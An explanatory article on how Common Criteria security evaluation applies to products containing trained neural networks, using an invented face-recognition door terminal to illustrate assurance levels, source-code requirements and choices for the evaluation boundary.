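# Common Criteria security evaluation of products that contain trained machine-learning models

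## What a Common Criteria evaluation examines, and what a trained model consists of

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, routers and operating systems. A developer states in writing what a product does for security, an accredited laboratory checks whether the statement is true, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Buyers, many of them governments, rely on the certificate because they cannot examine the product's internals themselves. According to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's study of how evaluations fail, an evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

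The Common Criteria evaluation method is poorly suited to products that contain a trained neural network. At the middle assurance levels and above, an evaluator reads design documents and source code and traces each security claim to the code that implements it. In a neural network, a training program sets the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour. An evaluator can inspect these numbers but cannot tell from them what the product will do.

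### History and current editions

The Common Criteria merged three earlier sets of criteria in the 1990s: the American TCSEC, the Canadian CTCPEC and the European ITSEC. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) dates the common text to 1994 and attributes it to the governments of the United States, Canada, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The governments wanted to spare vendors repeated evaluations of similar products. In November 2022 the participating governments issued the CC:2022 edition and a methodology for laboratories, CEM:2022. ISO and IEC publish these texts as ISO/IEC 15408 and ISO/IEC 18045. According to CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), the two 2022 versions do not differ in technical content. ISO and IEC have since published newer editions of some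 of these texts. Part 5, on predefined packages of requirements, appeared in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Part 1, on the general model (ISO/IEC, 2026), Part 3, on assurance requirements, and the methodology followed in May.

Certification bodies still work with the 2022 text. In late October 2026 it was the newest edition on CCRA's *Publications*, the official document list of the countries that recognise one another's certificates, and it has a set of mandatory errata. JISEC's *CC/CEM*, the Japanese scheme's page for applicants, listed the same edition in April, shortly before the new ISO parts appeared. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires laboratories to apply ISO/IEC 15408:2022 or CC:2022, though certificates under the older version 3.1 are still possible until the end of 2027. The December 2025 amendment, the European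 Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), did not change that rule. The errata run to 263 pages, and CCUF (2026), the users' forum, complained of the practical difficulty and pressed for early publication of the revised ISO text.

For a product that contains a neural network, the choice of edition probably matters little. ISO/IEC (2026) lists the main changes to Part 3 as revised terminology and one missing developer requirement. For the methodology, ISO/IEC (2026) lists revised terminology and updated work units. Neither list mentions machine learning. The working group behind both standards is treating the subject separately. Its *Liaison Statement* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026) includes AI among the technologies that may not fit the existing concept of a product under evaluation, and mentions a new project, ISO/IEC 26160, on extending the two standards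 to AI functions.

### The door terminal

The door terminal is an invented product. It hangs beside an office door and has a camera, a keypad and a wire to the lock. It opens the door for an enrolled face and rejects photographs and masks. If it doesn't recognize a face, it accepts a PIN instead, which it blocks after five wrong tries.

The PIN function is ordinary code, and its core fits in a few lines:

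```
if locked:
    refuse()
elif entered_pin == stored_pin:
    wrong_tries = 0
    open_door()
else:
    wrong_tries = wrong_tries + 1
    if wrong_tries >= 5:
        locked = True
```

If a PIN must lock after five wrong tries, an evaluator can trace that requirement to the line of code that contains the 5. If the programmer had typed `> 5`, the PIN would lock after the sixth wrong try, and the evaluator could find the mistake by reading the code.

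The face function is a neural network with 25 million weights. It takes a camera image and outputs a list of numbers that describes the face and a score for how likely the image is to show a photograph or a mask. A small amount of ordinary code compares the list with those stored at enrolment and the score with a limit, then opens the door or keeps it shut. An evaluator can read all of that code without learning how the terminal tells one face from another, or a real face from a mask, because that depends on the weights.

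### Who does what

CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the government edition of the methodology, distinguishes four roles. A sponsor commissions the evaluation, a developer makes the product and supplies the evidence, an evaluator at the laboratory carries out the evaluation, and an evaluation authority (in most countries, the certification body) oversees the work and issues the certificate. One company may be both sponsor and developer, as the maker of the door terminal would be. The other roles must go to separate organisations to prevent undue influence. However, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which weakens this separation. Security economists have long criticised this arrangement, as Patel recounts.

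The developer first writes a security target (ST), which states what the laboratory is to evaluate, against which threats, and with which claims. The product, or part of a product, under evaluation is the target of evaluation (TOE). The claims are written as security functional requirements (SFRs), drawn from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard. A PIN lock, for example, falls under class FIA, identification and authentication. For common types of product, a developer can start from a protection profile (PP), a reusable set of requirements for that type. The TOE security functionality (TSF) is everything that must work correctly for the claims to hold. If the ST for the door terminal claims that only enrolled faces open the door, the TSF includes the face-recognition network as well as the code that checks PINs.

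The ST also contains assurance requirements (SARs), which specify the evidence the developer must supply and what the evaluator must do with it. They apply to the whole TOE, including parts made by another company. A terminal manufacturer who bought the face network from a supplier would still have to provide evidence about it to the laboratory. In the EU scheme, the evidence includes source code where necessary, with safeguards against disclosure.

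Evaluators at the laboratory follow a methodology whose smallest steps are called work units. The verbs in these units have fixed meanings. "Check" means to reach a verdict by simple comparison, which takes no expertise, while "examine" means to reach one by expert analysis. Much of the work is hands-on. Patel describes an evaluator unboxing a router, following the vendor's manual to reach the configuration under test, sending the device deliberately broken certificates, and watching the network traffic to see whether the device rejects them for the right reason.

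Every verdict starts as inconclusive and becomes a pass or a fail. For a pass, the product must meet the requirement, and the evidence must be coherent and free of obvious contradictions. CCMB defines coherent evidence as "fully and completely understood by the evaluator". Incoherent evidence is grounds for failing the requirement, and a single fail makes the overall verdict a fail. In practice, the evaluator describes a problem in an observation report, and the developer can then repair the product or the document.

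The laboratory records its findings in a confidential evaluation technical report. The certification body compares this report with the evidence and confirms that the evaluator applied the methodology correctly. It then issues the certificate and publishes a certification report along with the ST.

### Assurance classes and levels

The standard groups assurance requirements into classes with three-letter codes. Six of them matter for an ordinary product:

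- ASE, security target evaluation: whether the ST is complete, consistent and precise enough to evaluate a product against.
- ADV, development: the interface descriptions, design documents and source code from which the evaluator works out how the product meets its claims.
- AGD, guidance documents: whether the manuals lead an administrator to the secure configuration and tell users how to stay in it.
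- ALC, life-cycle support: how the developer keeps track of versions, protects the development site, delivers the product and repairs flaws.
- ATE, tests: the developer's functional tests and the evaluator's own.
- AVA, vulnerability assessment: the evaluator's search for weaknesses and attempts to exploit them.

Further classes cover protection profiles and products assembled from separately evaluated components.

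Part 5 groups the assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels: EAL1 (functionally tested), EAL2 (structurally tested), EAL3 (methodically tested and checked), EAL4 (methodically designed, tested and reviewed), EAL5 (semiformally designed and tested), EAL6 (semiformally verified design and tested) and EAL7 (formally verified design and tested). The level indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Sun and colleagues stress that it does not measure how secure the product is, since two products at different levels may claim quite different functions. For example, a door terminal at EAL5 whose ST never mentions masks could be easier to fool than one at EAL2 whose ST does. The United States scheme no longer uses the levels and has every product of a type evaluated against the same protection profile, with no requirements added or left out.

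### What a certificate covers

A certification body issues a certificate to confirm that a laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against one ST, and followed the methodology. The certificate does not guarantee that the product has no vulnerabilities. It does not cover functions outside the TOE, other configurations or the next software version, so a vendor can obtain a certificate for a product whose most-used features the laboratory never examined. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, interviewed by Zorz (2026) in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, advises buyers to look first for the exact version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and the list of what is out of scope.

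Bakhtina's group matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Excluding smart cards, about six in ten became known after the certification date. That figure alone does not prove that the laboratories made mistakes, since some of the flaws may lie outside the evaluated part or depend on attacks that nobody knew at the time. But serious failures have occurred even in products certified at high assurance levels. Patel lists ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva, three weaknesses in such cryptographic products, and a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a small hole in the case and a paperclip.

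Under the EU scheme, a certificate normally lasts at most five years, and its holder undertakes to sell only products "strictly identical" to the certified version. For the door terminal, the weights have to be identical too, because a new weights file can change which faces open the door even if the code stays the same.

### What a trained model consists of

A model here means a trained neural network, which has an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how many neurons are in each layer, and which outputs feed which inputs. A programmer writes it as ordinary code, often a few hundred lines, which an evaluator can read. The weights are the numbers used in the network's computation. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights may do unrelated tasks, such as matching faces and sorting fruit.

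Training produces the weights from training data and training code, both of which usually stay with the developer. For the door terminal, the training data would be a large collection of face images, each labelled with the person it shows, and labelled images of printed photographs and masks. The training code is the program that runs through these images and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs agree with the labels. Its settings include the size of each adjustment and the random numbers from which the weights start. Enrolling a new employee at the door stores one more list of numbers in the terminal but does not change the weights, so it is not training.

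A toy network shows what kind of thing a weight is. Suppose a lamp beside the door lights one side of a real face more strongly than the other, while a flat print gets nearly even light. The network receives the brightness of the left cheek, $x_1$, and of the right cheek, $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. It has three neurons:

$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1 \cdot x_1 - 1 \cdot x_2)$

$h_2 = \max(0,\; -1 \cdot x_1 + 1 \cdot x_2)$

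$y = 1 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2$

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the first two neurons replace a negative sum with zero. The terminal treats the image as a real face if $y$ is above 0.3. For example, a face with cheek values of 0.8 and 0.2 gives $y = 0.6$ and passes, while a print with values of 0.50 and 0.45 gives $y = 0.05$ and fails.

The first of the six weights, the 1 that multiplies $x_1$ in $h_1$, is hard to check on its own against the requirement "the terminal rejects photographs". For a face lit from the other side, with inputs 0.2 and 0.8, the first neuron returns zero, and it would still do so if the weight were 2 or 3. The weight's effect on other faces depends on the rest of the network. If the last weight, the one on $h_2$, is changed from 1 to −1, the output becomes $x_1 - x_2$ and the terminal rejects every real person lit from the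 right, although the first weight is unchanged.

There is also no single correct value for an evaluator to check a weight against. Multiplying both weights in $h_1$ by 10 and the weight on $h_1$ in the last line by 0.1 leaves $y$ the same for every possible input. Swapping the two neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ also leaves $y$ unchanged, but puts a −1 where the 1 used to be. An evaluator who compared the weights files would find different numbers even though the terminal behaves the same.

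Training explains why no note in the margin could help. Suppose the developer shows the network a face with cheeks at 0.8 and 0.3, for which $y$ is 0.5, and the label calls for 0.6. With the squared error $L = (y - 0.6)^2$ as the measure of the mistake, the training code changes each weight $w$ by the rule

$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial w}$

where $\eta$ is the step size, say 0.1. For the first weight the derivative is $2 \cdot (0.5 - 0.6) \cdot 0.8 = -0.16$, so the weight goes from 1 to 1.016. No programmer chose 1.016 to make the terminal reject photographs. It came out of one image, one label and a step size, and in a real network each weight is the sum of a great many such steps from a random start.

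The toy network is small enough to understand as a whole. A little algebra shows that $y$ is the difference in brightness between the cheeks, whichever is brighter, and an evaluator could compare that with a requirement. The weights and architecture of any such network together determine its behaviour completely, just as source code does, but with 25 million weights this algebraic approach no longer works. The inputs are single pixels, which have no meaning of their own as "left cheek" has. Every neuron of the kind used for $h_1$ is either at zero or not, and each combination gives a different formula for the output. Two neurons have at most four combinations, while 300 have up to $2^{300}$, a number with 91 digits. Reading the 25 million weights at one per second without a break would take more than nine months.

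An evaluator can therefore check the weights file, in the methodology's sense, by comparing its version number or checksum with the one in the ST. Examining the file for the property "rejects masks" is difficult because a pass requires evidence that the evaluator fully understands. How much this matters depends on whether the chosen assurance requirements call for the weights as evidence. If the evaluation relies on interface descriptions, manuals and tests, the evaluator does not open the file.

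## What each assurance level asks to see of design and source code

The requirements in class ADV, development, mainly determine whether an evaluator ever opens the door terminal's weights file. For an ordinary product, the class has six families, each covering one kind of document or code. A higher number after a family's name means stricter requirements, and a developer who meets ADV_FSP.4 also meets ADV_FSP.1 to ADV_FSP.3. In its errata, CCMB, the board that maintains the standard, divides the families into two groups. Four of them, the functional specification, the design, the source code and the formal model, help show that a security function works as specified. The other two, the security architecture and the internal structure, help show that an attacker cannot corrupt or bypass it, which CCMB considers arguably harder.

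### Interfaces, architecture and design

In the functional specification (ADV_FSP), the developer lists the TSF interfaces, which are the points where a person or another device can reach the security functions. On the door terminal these include the keypad, the camera and a port for the administrator. EAL1 requires only a basic specification. EAL4 is the first level to require a complete one, which gives each interface's purpose, method of use, parameters, actions and error messages. From EAL5 the developer writes the specification in a semiformal style, a restricted notation with defined meanings, and also explains any error message in the code that no interface can trigger.

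The evaluator first checks a table that links each SFR to its interfaces, then examines whether the specification covers the SFRs completely and accurately. The links must be detailed enough to be useful. In one CCMB example, three interfaces together enforce an access control requirement with ten rules. The evaluator has to link each rule to its interface, because linking the whole requirement to all three would hide a missing rule. In CCMB's example of inaccuracy, the ST claims access control lists, but the only matching interface offers Unix-style protection bits, which are much cruder. Some requirements, such as erasing leftover data from memory, hardly show at any interface, so the evaluator looks for them in the design instead.

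Developers often get the functional specification wrong. Patel reports specifications assembled from datasheets, which describe what the product is for but not what its interfaces do. The laboratory returns such a specification for revision until the evaluator can check claims against it.

From EAL2, the developer also supplies a security architecture description (ADV_ARC) of how the product starts up safely, protects itself from tampering, keeps untrusted parts away from trusted ones and prevents anyone from bypassing its security functions. For the door terminal, the evaluator might ask what happens when somebody enters four wrong PINs and then disconnects the power. If the terminal keeps the count of wrong tries only in working memory, the count returns to zero and the attacker can keep guessing, even though the code that checks PINs is correct. The developer should therefore state in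 the architecture description that the terminal stores the count in permanent memory and reads it back at start-up.

The design (ADV_TDS) is also required from EAL2. In it, the developer divides the product into subsystems and, from EAL4, into modules. The developer describes why these parts communicate and, for modules, exactly how, including the structure of the messages. The detail required for a module depends on its role. In the terminal, the module that checks PINs enforces an SFR and needs a full description. A storage module that keeps the count supports the SFR, and a module that dims the display should have no effect on it, so a shorter description may be enough for these two. The evaluator uses the design to understand how the product works internally, and then to judge whether the functional specification and the tests are adequate.

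### Source code

The standard's term for source code is "implementation representation" (ADV_IMP). CCMB defines this as the least abstract representation of the TSF, from which the developer creates the TSF without further refining the design. For a chip, it can also be hardware diagrams, code in a hardware description language or layout data. ADV_IMP.1 sets three requirements, and the methodology has one work unit for each.

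Under work unit ADV_IMP.1-1, the implementation representation must be detailed enough that "the TSF may be generated without further design decisions". The evaluator checks that the developer has not supplied pseudocode, because turning it into a program would still require design decisions.

Under work unit ADV_IMP.1-2, the developer must supply the code "in the form used by the development personnel", so a copy pasted into a word processor does not count. According to CCMB, having the original files lets the evaluator run automated analysis tools and be more confident that the developer built the product from them. The evaluator also needs information about the development tools, since a compiler directive can exclude parts of a C program from the finished product.

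Some developers obfuscate their source code, running it through a program that scrambles it before compilation so that competitors and attackers cannot read it. Under this work unit, CCMB requires these developers to supply the unscrambled original, because scrambled forms "introduce significant barriers to understanding and analysis". This applies even though the scrambled version is arguably closer to the product, because the compiler works on it. The developer must also supply details of the scrambling tool, which the evaluator uses to gain confidence that the scrambling did not damage a security mechanism.

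Work unit ADV_IMP.1-3 requires the evaluator to "examine" whether the mapping between the design and a sample of the code is accurate, whereas the first two units require only a "check". If the design describes a login module, for example, and authentication is important enough, the evaluator reads the corresponding code and verifies that it provides the service described. It can also be worth verifying that the code accepts the parameters listed in the functional specification.

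The developer must make all the code available, but the evaluator reads only part of it. CCMB considers a full reading impractical in almost all cases and does not expect it to give more assurance than a well-chosen sample. It encourages evaluators to choose the sample from the areas that will matter most in later testing and vulnerability analysis. The developer can map all the code to the design in advance, or map only the sample once the evaluator has chosen it. Waiting saves work but halts the evaluation while the developer prepares the mapping.

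Under ADV_IMP.2 the developer no longer has this choice and must map everything. In a fourth work unit, the evaluator checks that every part of the design has code and every part of the code has a place in the design. The evaluator need not read every file to do this. It is enough that the developer assigns each source file to a module and that the file names, folders or build procedure make the assignment plausible. CCMB suggests that the evaluator check the level of detail by running or watching the build, where possible, and comparing the result with the delivered product. This may be easier and more reliable than sampling the code, and it may also serve to check the form.

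### Internal structure and the formal model

The ADV_INT family covers whether people can understand the code. It applies to the whole TSF from EAL5. A version for a selected part of the TSF also exists, but none of the seven levels uses it. The developer defines "well-structured" for the product and shows that the TSF meets the definition. For ordinary procedural software, the definition covers how the developer divided the program into modules, the coding standards, how strongly modules may depend on one another (coupling), and how closely the contents of each module must belong together (cohesion). From EAL6, the TSF must also not be overly complex. A developer can measure complexity by counting decision points and possible paths through the code.

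CCMB acknowledges that these criteria come from procedural software. For other technologies, such as object-oriented programs or smart-card processors, the evaluator asks the certification body which criteria are adequate. CCMB also reminds evaluators to be open to plausible definitions from the developer. For example, if a developer can justify that a complexity measure is a smart-card industry standard, the evaluator should usually accept it. The stated purpose is still a TSF that people can easily understand and completely analyse.

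At EAL6 and EAL7 the developer also supplies a formal model (ADV_SPM), a mathematical description of the security functions that has nothing to do with a trained model. For the PIN lock, let $w$ be the number of wrong tries since the last correct PIN or the last reset by an administrator. The formal model would consist of a few rules:

- if $w < 5$ and the PIN is correct, the door opens and $w$ becomes 0;
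- if $w < 5$ and the PIN is wrong, the door stays shut and $w$ becomes $w + 1$;
- if $w = 5$, the door stays shut for every PIN, and only an administrator can set $w$ back to 0.

The developer then states the security objectives as formal properties, such as "after five wrong tries in a row no PIN opens the door until an administrator resets the count", and proves that the rules imply them. The evaluator repeats the proof by following the developer's instructions and confirms that the result is the same. Omitting even one SFR or security objective leads to a fail, so at these levels the developer of the door terminal would also have to formalise the claim about faces.

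The developer has to show that the formal model corresponds to the functional specification. Between that specification and the source code, the evaluator relies on the design documents, the mapping and the tests, so even the formal model does not amount to a proof about the code.

### The seven levels

Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) combines these components into the evaluation assurance levels. Two columns of the table, ATE_DPT and AVA_VAN, belong to other classes. ATE_DPT sets how deep into the design the developer's tests must go, from the basic design at EAL3 to the source code at EAL7. AVA_VAN sets how thoroughly the evaluator searches for vulnerabilities and how capable an attacker the product must resist. The October 2025 errata reprinted the table without changing these entries.

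| Level | ADV_FSP | ADV_ARC | ADV_TDS | ADV_IMP | ADV_INT | ADV_SPM | ATE_DPT | AVA_VAN | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | not required |
| EAL2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 2 | not required |
| EAL3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | not required |
| EAL4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 3 | **first required**, with a sample mapped to the design |
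| EAL5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | as at EAL4 |
| EAL6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | **all of it mapped to the design** |
| EAL7 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | as at EAL6 |

Part 5 confirms both thresholds. It lists "the implementation representation for the entire TSF" among EAL4's additions to EAL3, and it lists ADV_IMP.2, "Complete mapping of the implementation representation of the TSF", for EAL6. At EAL3 the developer must already keep the source code under configuration management but does not have to show it to the evaluator.

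A developer may add components to a level but may not remove any. The Common Criteria do not recognise a claim such as "EAL4 without ADV_IMP". A terminal maker who could not supply an acceptable implementation representation would have to claim EAL3, add other components to it, and justify what each addition is worth. The rule also prevents a laboratory from skipping work units that do not fit an unusual product.

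According to Part 5, EAL4 is the highest level a developer is likely to reach economically with an existing product line. In practice, EAL7 is limited to products with narrow security functions that suit extensive formal analysis.

### Tracing the PIN lockout

Suppose the maker of the door terminal claims EAL4. In the catalogue of functional requirements, the component FIA_AFL.1 (authentication failure handling) covers repeated wrong PINs. In the ST, the maker fills in the number of failed attempts and the consequence, and chooses whether the product acts when that number is "met" or "surpassed". The maker enters five, chooses "met", and writes that the terminal then blocks the PIN until an administrator resets it.

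The evaluator finds two interfaces for this requirement in the functional specification. One is the keypad, which takes four digits. The terminal then opens the door, refuses the PIN, or refuses it and shows "PIN blocked". The other is the administrator's port, which has a reset command. If the developer had linked the requirement only to the keypad, the evaluator would have asked how the blocked state ends.

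The design assigns the lockout to a module called "PIN check" and states its purpose, which is to compare the entry with the stored PIN, count wrong tries and block after the fifth. The module uses a storage module to keep the count and a door module to open the lock.

In the source code, the evaluator turns to the file that the developer mapped to this module. The lines that matter most are these:

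```
wrong_tries = wrong_tries + 1
if wrong_tries >= 5:
    locked = True
```

The operator `>=` implements "met", whereas `>` would implement "surpassed". The evaluator also confirms that the code tests `locked` before it compares any PIN, and then searches the rest of the program for `locked`, `wrong_tries` and `open_door`. The search should find the reset command, which clears `locked` and `wrong_tries`, and the face function, which also opens the door, and any other result would need an explanation.

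Finally, the evaluator looks at the tests. In one test, the tester enters five wrong PINs and then the correct one, and the door must stay shut. The last PIN has to be correct because the terminal would refuse a wrong one whether or not it was blocked. Patel describes the same difficulty with encrypted connections, where a recording of a rejected password shows that the device closed the connection but not why. In a second test, the tester enters four wrong PINs and then the correct one, and the door must open.

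These two tests cover very little by themselves. There are about $10^{20}$ ways to enter five wrong four-digit PINs in a row, and the tester has tried one. But the evaluator has read the code and knows that the program uses the digits only in a single comparison with the stored PIN. Every wrong PIN takes the same path through the program, so one sequence can stand for all the others. Much of the value of source code to an evaluator is that it lets them draw conclusions about every possible input from a few tests.

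An evaluator may also discover a possible attack by reading the code. The terminal compares the PIN first and adds to the count afterwards. If an attacker could tell from the power consumption that the comparison had failed, and cut the power before the terminal stored the new count, the wrong try would not be counted. Smart card programmers prevent this by raising the count before the comparison. Tracing the requirement through to its test does not reveal the weakness, because the code meets the requirement. The evaluator has to look for it separately, in the vulnerability analysis.

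### What the trace relies on

The evaluator could trace the lockout from the ST to the test only because four assumptions held. These assumptions are rarely stated because ordinary software usually meets them well enough.

The requirements rely on source code being readable. A person who knows the programming language can tell what `wrong_tries >= 5` does, and the programmer chose names that describe what the numbers stand for. The rule about obfuscated code protects this assumption, but the remedy it prescribes depends on a readable original, which trained weights don't have.

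The evaluator looked for the lockout in one file because the design placed it there. CCMB expects the modules in the code to match the modules in the design one to one. Ordinary programs sometimes violate modularity too. In a language such as C, a faulty display module can write past the end of its own memory and overwrite `wrong_tries`, even though the design shows no connection between the two. The security architecture description has to explain what prevents such overwriting.

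The mapping between claims and code is meant to show that every claim has code that implements it and that every piece of code serves a stated purpose. Without the second requirement, the program could contain a routine that opens the door for the PIN 0000 without contradicting any document. Below EAL6, the evaluator confirms the mapping only for a sample. At EAL6 the mapping covers everything, but file names can be enough to make it plausible, so a hidden routine in a file with an innocent name might still go unnoticed.

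An evaluator who reads a sample of the code can reasonably draw conclusions about the rest if the same team wrote all of it to the same coding standards, and if a mistake in one place doesn't change the meaning of code elsewhere. A sample gives good evidence about habits, such as whether the programmers check the length of every input, but poor evidence about a single deliberate backdoor.

### Evaluations without source code

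For many certificates, no evaluator reads any source code. According to Part 5, a laboratory should be able to carry out an EAL1 evaluation without help from the developer. At EAL2 and EAL3, the developer supplies interface descriptions, design documents and test results, but not source code. The protection profiles of the United States scheme do not require source code either, and evaluators there rely largely on tests of the running product. Patel gives the example of an ST that lists twelve cipher suites, the combinations of algorithms that a device offers for encrypted connections. The evaluator tries to connect with each and finds that only nine work.

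Tests of this kind find many false claims, and they work the same way whether a programmer wrote the function or a training program produced it. But the evaluator can no longer use the argument that let two PIN tests stand for $10^{20}$ sequences. The evaluator also has less information when searching for vulnerabilities. At EAL4 the evaluator bases the search on the source code, design, interfaces and manuals, but at EAL2 and EAL3 the source code is not included.

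### Flaws in certified products

The ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva vulnerabilities were present in products certified at high assurance levels, even though evaluators at those levels can ask to see any part of the source code.

ROCA was a flaw in a software library that generated RSA keys on widely used security chips. The security of an RSA key depends on two large secret primes that nobody can guess. To save time, the library constructed primes of the form

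$p = k \cdot M + (65537^a \bmod M)$

where $M$ is a product of many small primes and only $k$ and $a$ vary. This left so few candidates that an attacker could compute the private key from the public key for some common key lengths. In TPM-Fail and Minerva, the time a device took to produce a digital signature depended on a secret number that it used once per signature. By timing many signatures, an attacker could work out the signing key.

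In all three cases, the products did what a functional requirement would normally specify. The library generated working keys of the right length, and the devices produced valid signatures. A trace like the one for the PIN lockout would probably have found nothing wrong, because the weakness lay in the choice of primes or in the timing, which such a requirement usually doesn't cover. The power-cut attack on the PIN counter exploits the same kind of weakness.

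Three cases cannot show how often evaluations miss something. To measure that, researchers such as Bakhtina's group at Masaryk University have collected the public certificates in bulk and matched them with databases of known vulnerabilities. The group's figure for vulnerabilities that became known after certification does not show whether certified products have fewer of them than similar uncertified ones, or whether reading the source code helped. Popular products also attract more researchers, which raises the number of vulnerabilities found in them. Patel's study of evaluation failures cannot answer these questions either. Patel makes no claims about frequency and acknowledges that the study draws on one evaluator's experience at a single American laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

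Defenders of certification can reply that it never guaranteed flawless products. In Patel's view, many apparent failures become predictable once buyers understand how narrow a certificate's claim is. This is a fair reading of the certificate, and it answers complaints about functions the laboratory never examined.

The reply is weaker for the upper levels. Part 5 describes the vulnerability analysis at EAL6 and EAL7 as "demonstrating resistance to penetration attackers with a high attack potential", and it makes similar statements about weaker attackers at EAL2 to EAL5. These are claims about the product as well as the procedure. If researchers later extract a key with moderate effort, the claim was wrong, unless the attack depends on a technique unknown at the time of the evaluation. That excuse is hard to accept for TPM-Fail and Minerva, because cryptographers had known about timing attacks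 since 1996.

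## Drawing the evaluation boundary and writing claims for a learned function

The developer writes the ST and so decides, before the laboratory has seen any design documents, how much of the evaluation will concern the model. The developer can leave the model out of the TOE, put it in the TOE but keep it out of the TSF, make it part of the TSF, or combine the product with a model that already has its own certificate.

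To decide whether the model belongs in the TSF, the developer can ask whether a security claim would still hold if an attacker could pick every output of the model. If it would, the claim doesn't depend on the model, and the model can stay outside the TSF. If it wouldn't, the developer has to include the model in the TSF, assume in writing that the model works, or drop the claim.

### Outside the TOE

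The maker of the door terminal could define the TOE as the keypad, the PIN function and the code that drives the lock. The face network would then count as software outside the TOE, even though it is in the same case. In the ST, the maker would assume that the face function reports a match only for enrolled people, and would turn this assumption into a security objective for the operational environment (everything around the TOE).

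This choice requires very little evidence about the model, and nobody has to test it by holding a photograph up to the camera. According to CCMB, the evaluator determines that the ST identifies the extra software the product needs and explains each assumption well enough for customers to tell whether their environment matches it. The justification connecting an objective to an assumption can be as short as "Security Objective X directly upholds Assumption Y".

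The certificate would cover the PIN lockout and the opening of the door when a match signal arrives, but not whether the match was correct. An evaluator could reasonably object to the assumption, because an office manager cannot check whether a face network rejects masks. Switching the camera off in the evaluated configuration would be more honest. The ST would then need no assumption about faces, but customers who switched the camera on would no longer be using the certified configuration.

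If the ST calls the product a face recognition terminal but the certification does not cover face recognition, customers will still expect it to be certified, and the evaluator must determine that the overview adequately discusses its absence. An ST may mention security features that the laboratory did not evaluate, but outside the introduction it must label them as unevaluated each time, and a single missing label fails the work unit.

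### Inside the TOE but outside the TSF

Suppose the maker redesigns the terminal so that the door needs both a face and a PIN. The line that opens the door becomes:

```
if face_matches and entered_pin == stored_pin:
    open_door()
```

The ST claims that nobody can open the door without the PIN. This claim holds whatever the model outputs. If the model reports a match for every image, an intruder still needs the PIN. If it never reports a match, everyone is locked out, which is inconvenient but does not violate the claim.

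Most of the evidence now concerns the security architecture. The developer has to show that neither the model nor the software that runs it can reach the lock by another route. That software is often large, and it processes images of whoever stands in front of the camera. If a flaw in the image decoder let a crafted picture overwrite `locked` or call `open_door`, the line above would give no protection. The developer could run the network in a separate process that has no access to the lock and can only return yes or no. The evaluator could then test the separation by replacing the network with a program that returns arbitrary and malformed values.

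Since the source code requirement at EAL4 covers only the TSF, the developer would in principle not have to supply the weights. They would still have to justify classifying the model as a component that cannot affect the claims.

The certificate gives the buyer no assurance about the camera. A buyer who pays for a camera as well as a keypad probably wants a stolen PIN to be useless on its own. That claim does not hold if we assume an attacker controls the model's output, because the attacker then needs only the PIN.

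### Inside the TSF

In the original terminal, a face alone opens the door. If the ST claims that the terminal keeps strangers out, the model is part of the TSF, even if ordinary code surrounds it. Every assurance requirement of the chosen level then applies to the model. The developer describes the camera as an interface, includes the network in the design and tests it. The evaluator looks for ways to fool the network. From EAL4, the developer must also provide an implementation representation.

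The ST must list each separately delivered part of the TOE with its format and a unique identifier. If the maker offers the weights as a download, they need their own entry. If they are built into the firmware, the ST may identify them only through the firmware's version number.

This choice produces the certificate closest to what a buyer of a face terminal wants to know. The certificate still does not cover lighting conditions that the ST does not name, attackers more capable than the assurance level assumes, or any later weights file.

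### Evaluated separately and composed

The supplier of the face network could have it certified as a component, and the terminal maker could build on that certificate. The standard's assurance class for this is ACO, which would treat the face component as the base component and the rest of the terminal as the dependent component. The standard also has requirements for products that run on a certified platform, such as smart card applications on a certified chip.

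The ST for the combined product must address every assumption in the component's ST, either by repeating it or by adding a function that fulfils it. Suppose the face component's ST assumes indoor light and a camera connection that nobody can insert images into. The terminal maker could encrypt the connection and pass the assumption about light on to the customer. The requirements that the terminal places on the component must also be consistent with the claims in the component's ST. If the terminal relies on the component to reject masks, but the component's ST claims only that it can tell people apart, the evaluator should find the gap. The combined ST must also state which of the component's features it leaves out.

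Composition means the terminal maker need not ask the supplier for confidential design documents, but it adds no evidence about the model beyond what the first laboratory gathered. It also suits models less well than ordinary code. A library that compares PINs returns the same result in any device, whereas the error rate of a face network depends on the lens, the mounting height and the light. A rate measured with the supplier's camera may not hold for the terminal's camera. The supplier would have to name the permitted cameras in the component's ST, or the second laboratory would have to measure the rate again.

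### Evaluations that cover too little

Patel describes three ways to get the boundary wrong, including drawing it too broadly or too narrowly. If it is too broad, the developer promises evidence about parts that other companies control, and the evaluation stalls. This would happen to a terminal maker that included a purchased neural network whose supplier refuses to discuss its design. If the boundary is too narrow, the certificate excludes what customers rely on.

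The third mistake, which is harder to notice, is to assign one security function after another to the environment. In Patel's example, the developer states in the ST that a company directory handles authentication, so authentication becomes an assumption that nobody evaluates. Each assignment may be reasonable, but enough of them leave evaluators with almost nothing to examine.

An ST contains a rationale that links each threat and assumption to the objectives that deal with it. For a hollow evaluation of the door terminal, it might look like this:

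| Threat or assumption | Objective |
|---|---|
| T.GUESS: an attacker tries PINs until one works | O.LOCKOUT |
| T.STRANGER: a person who is not enrolled shows their own face | OE.FACE |
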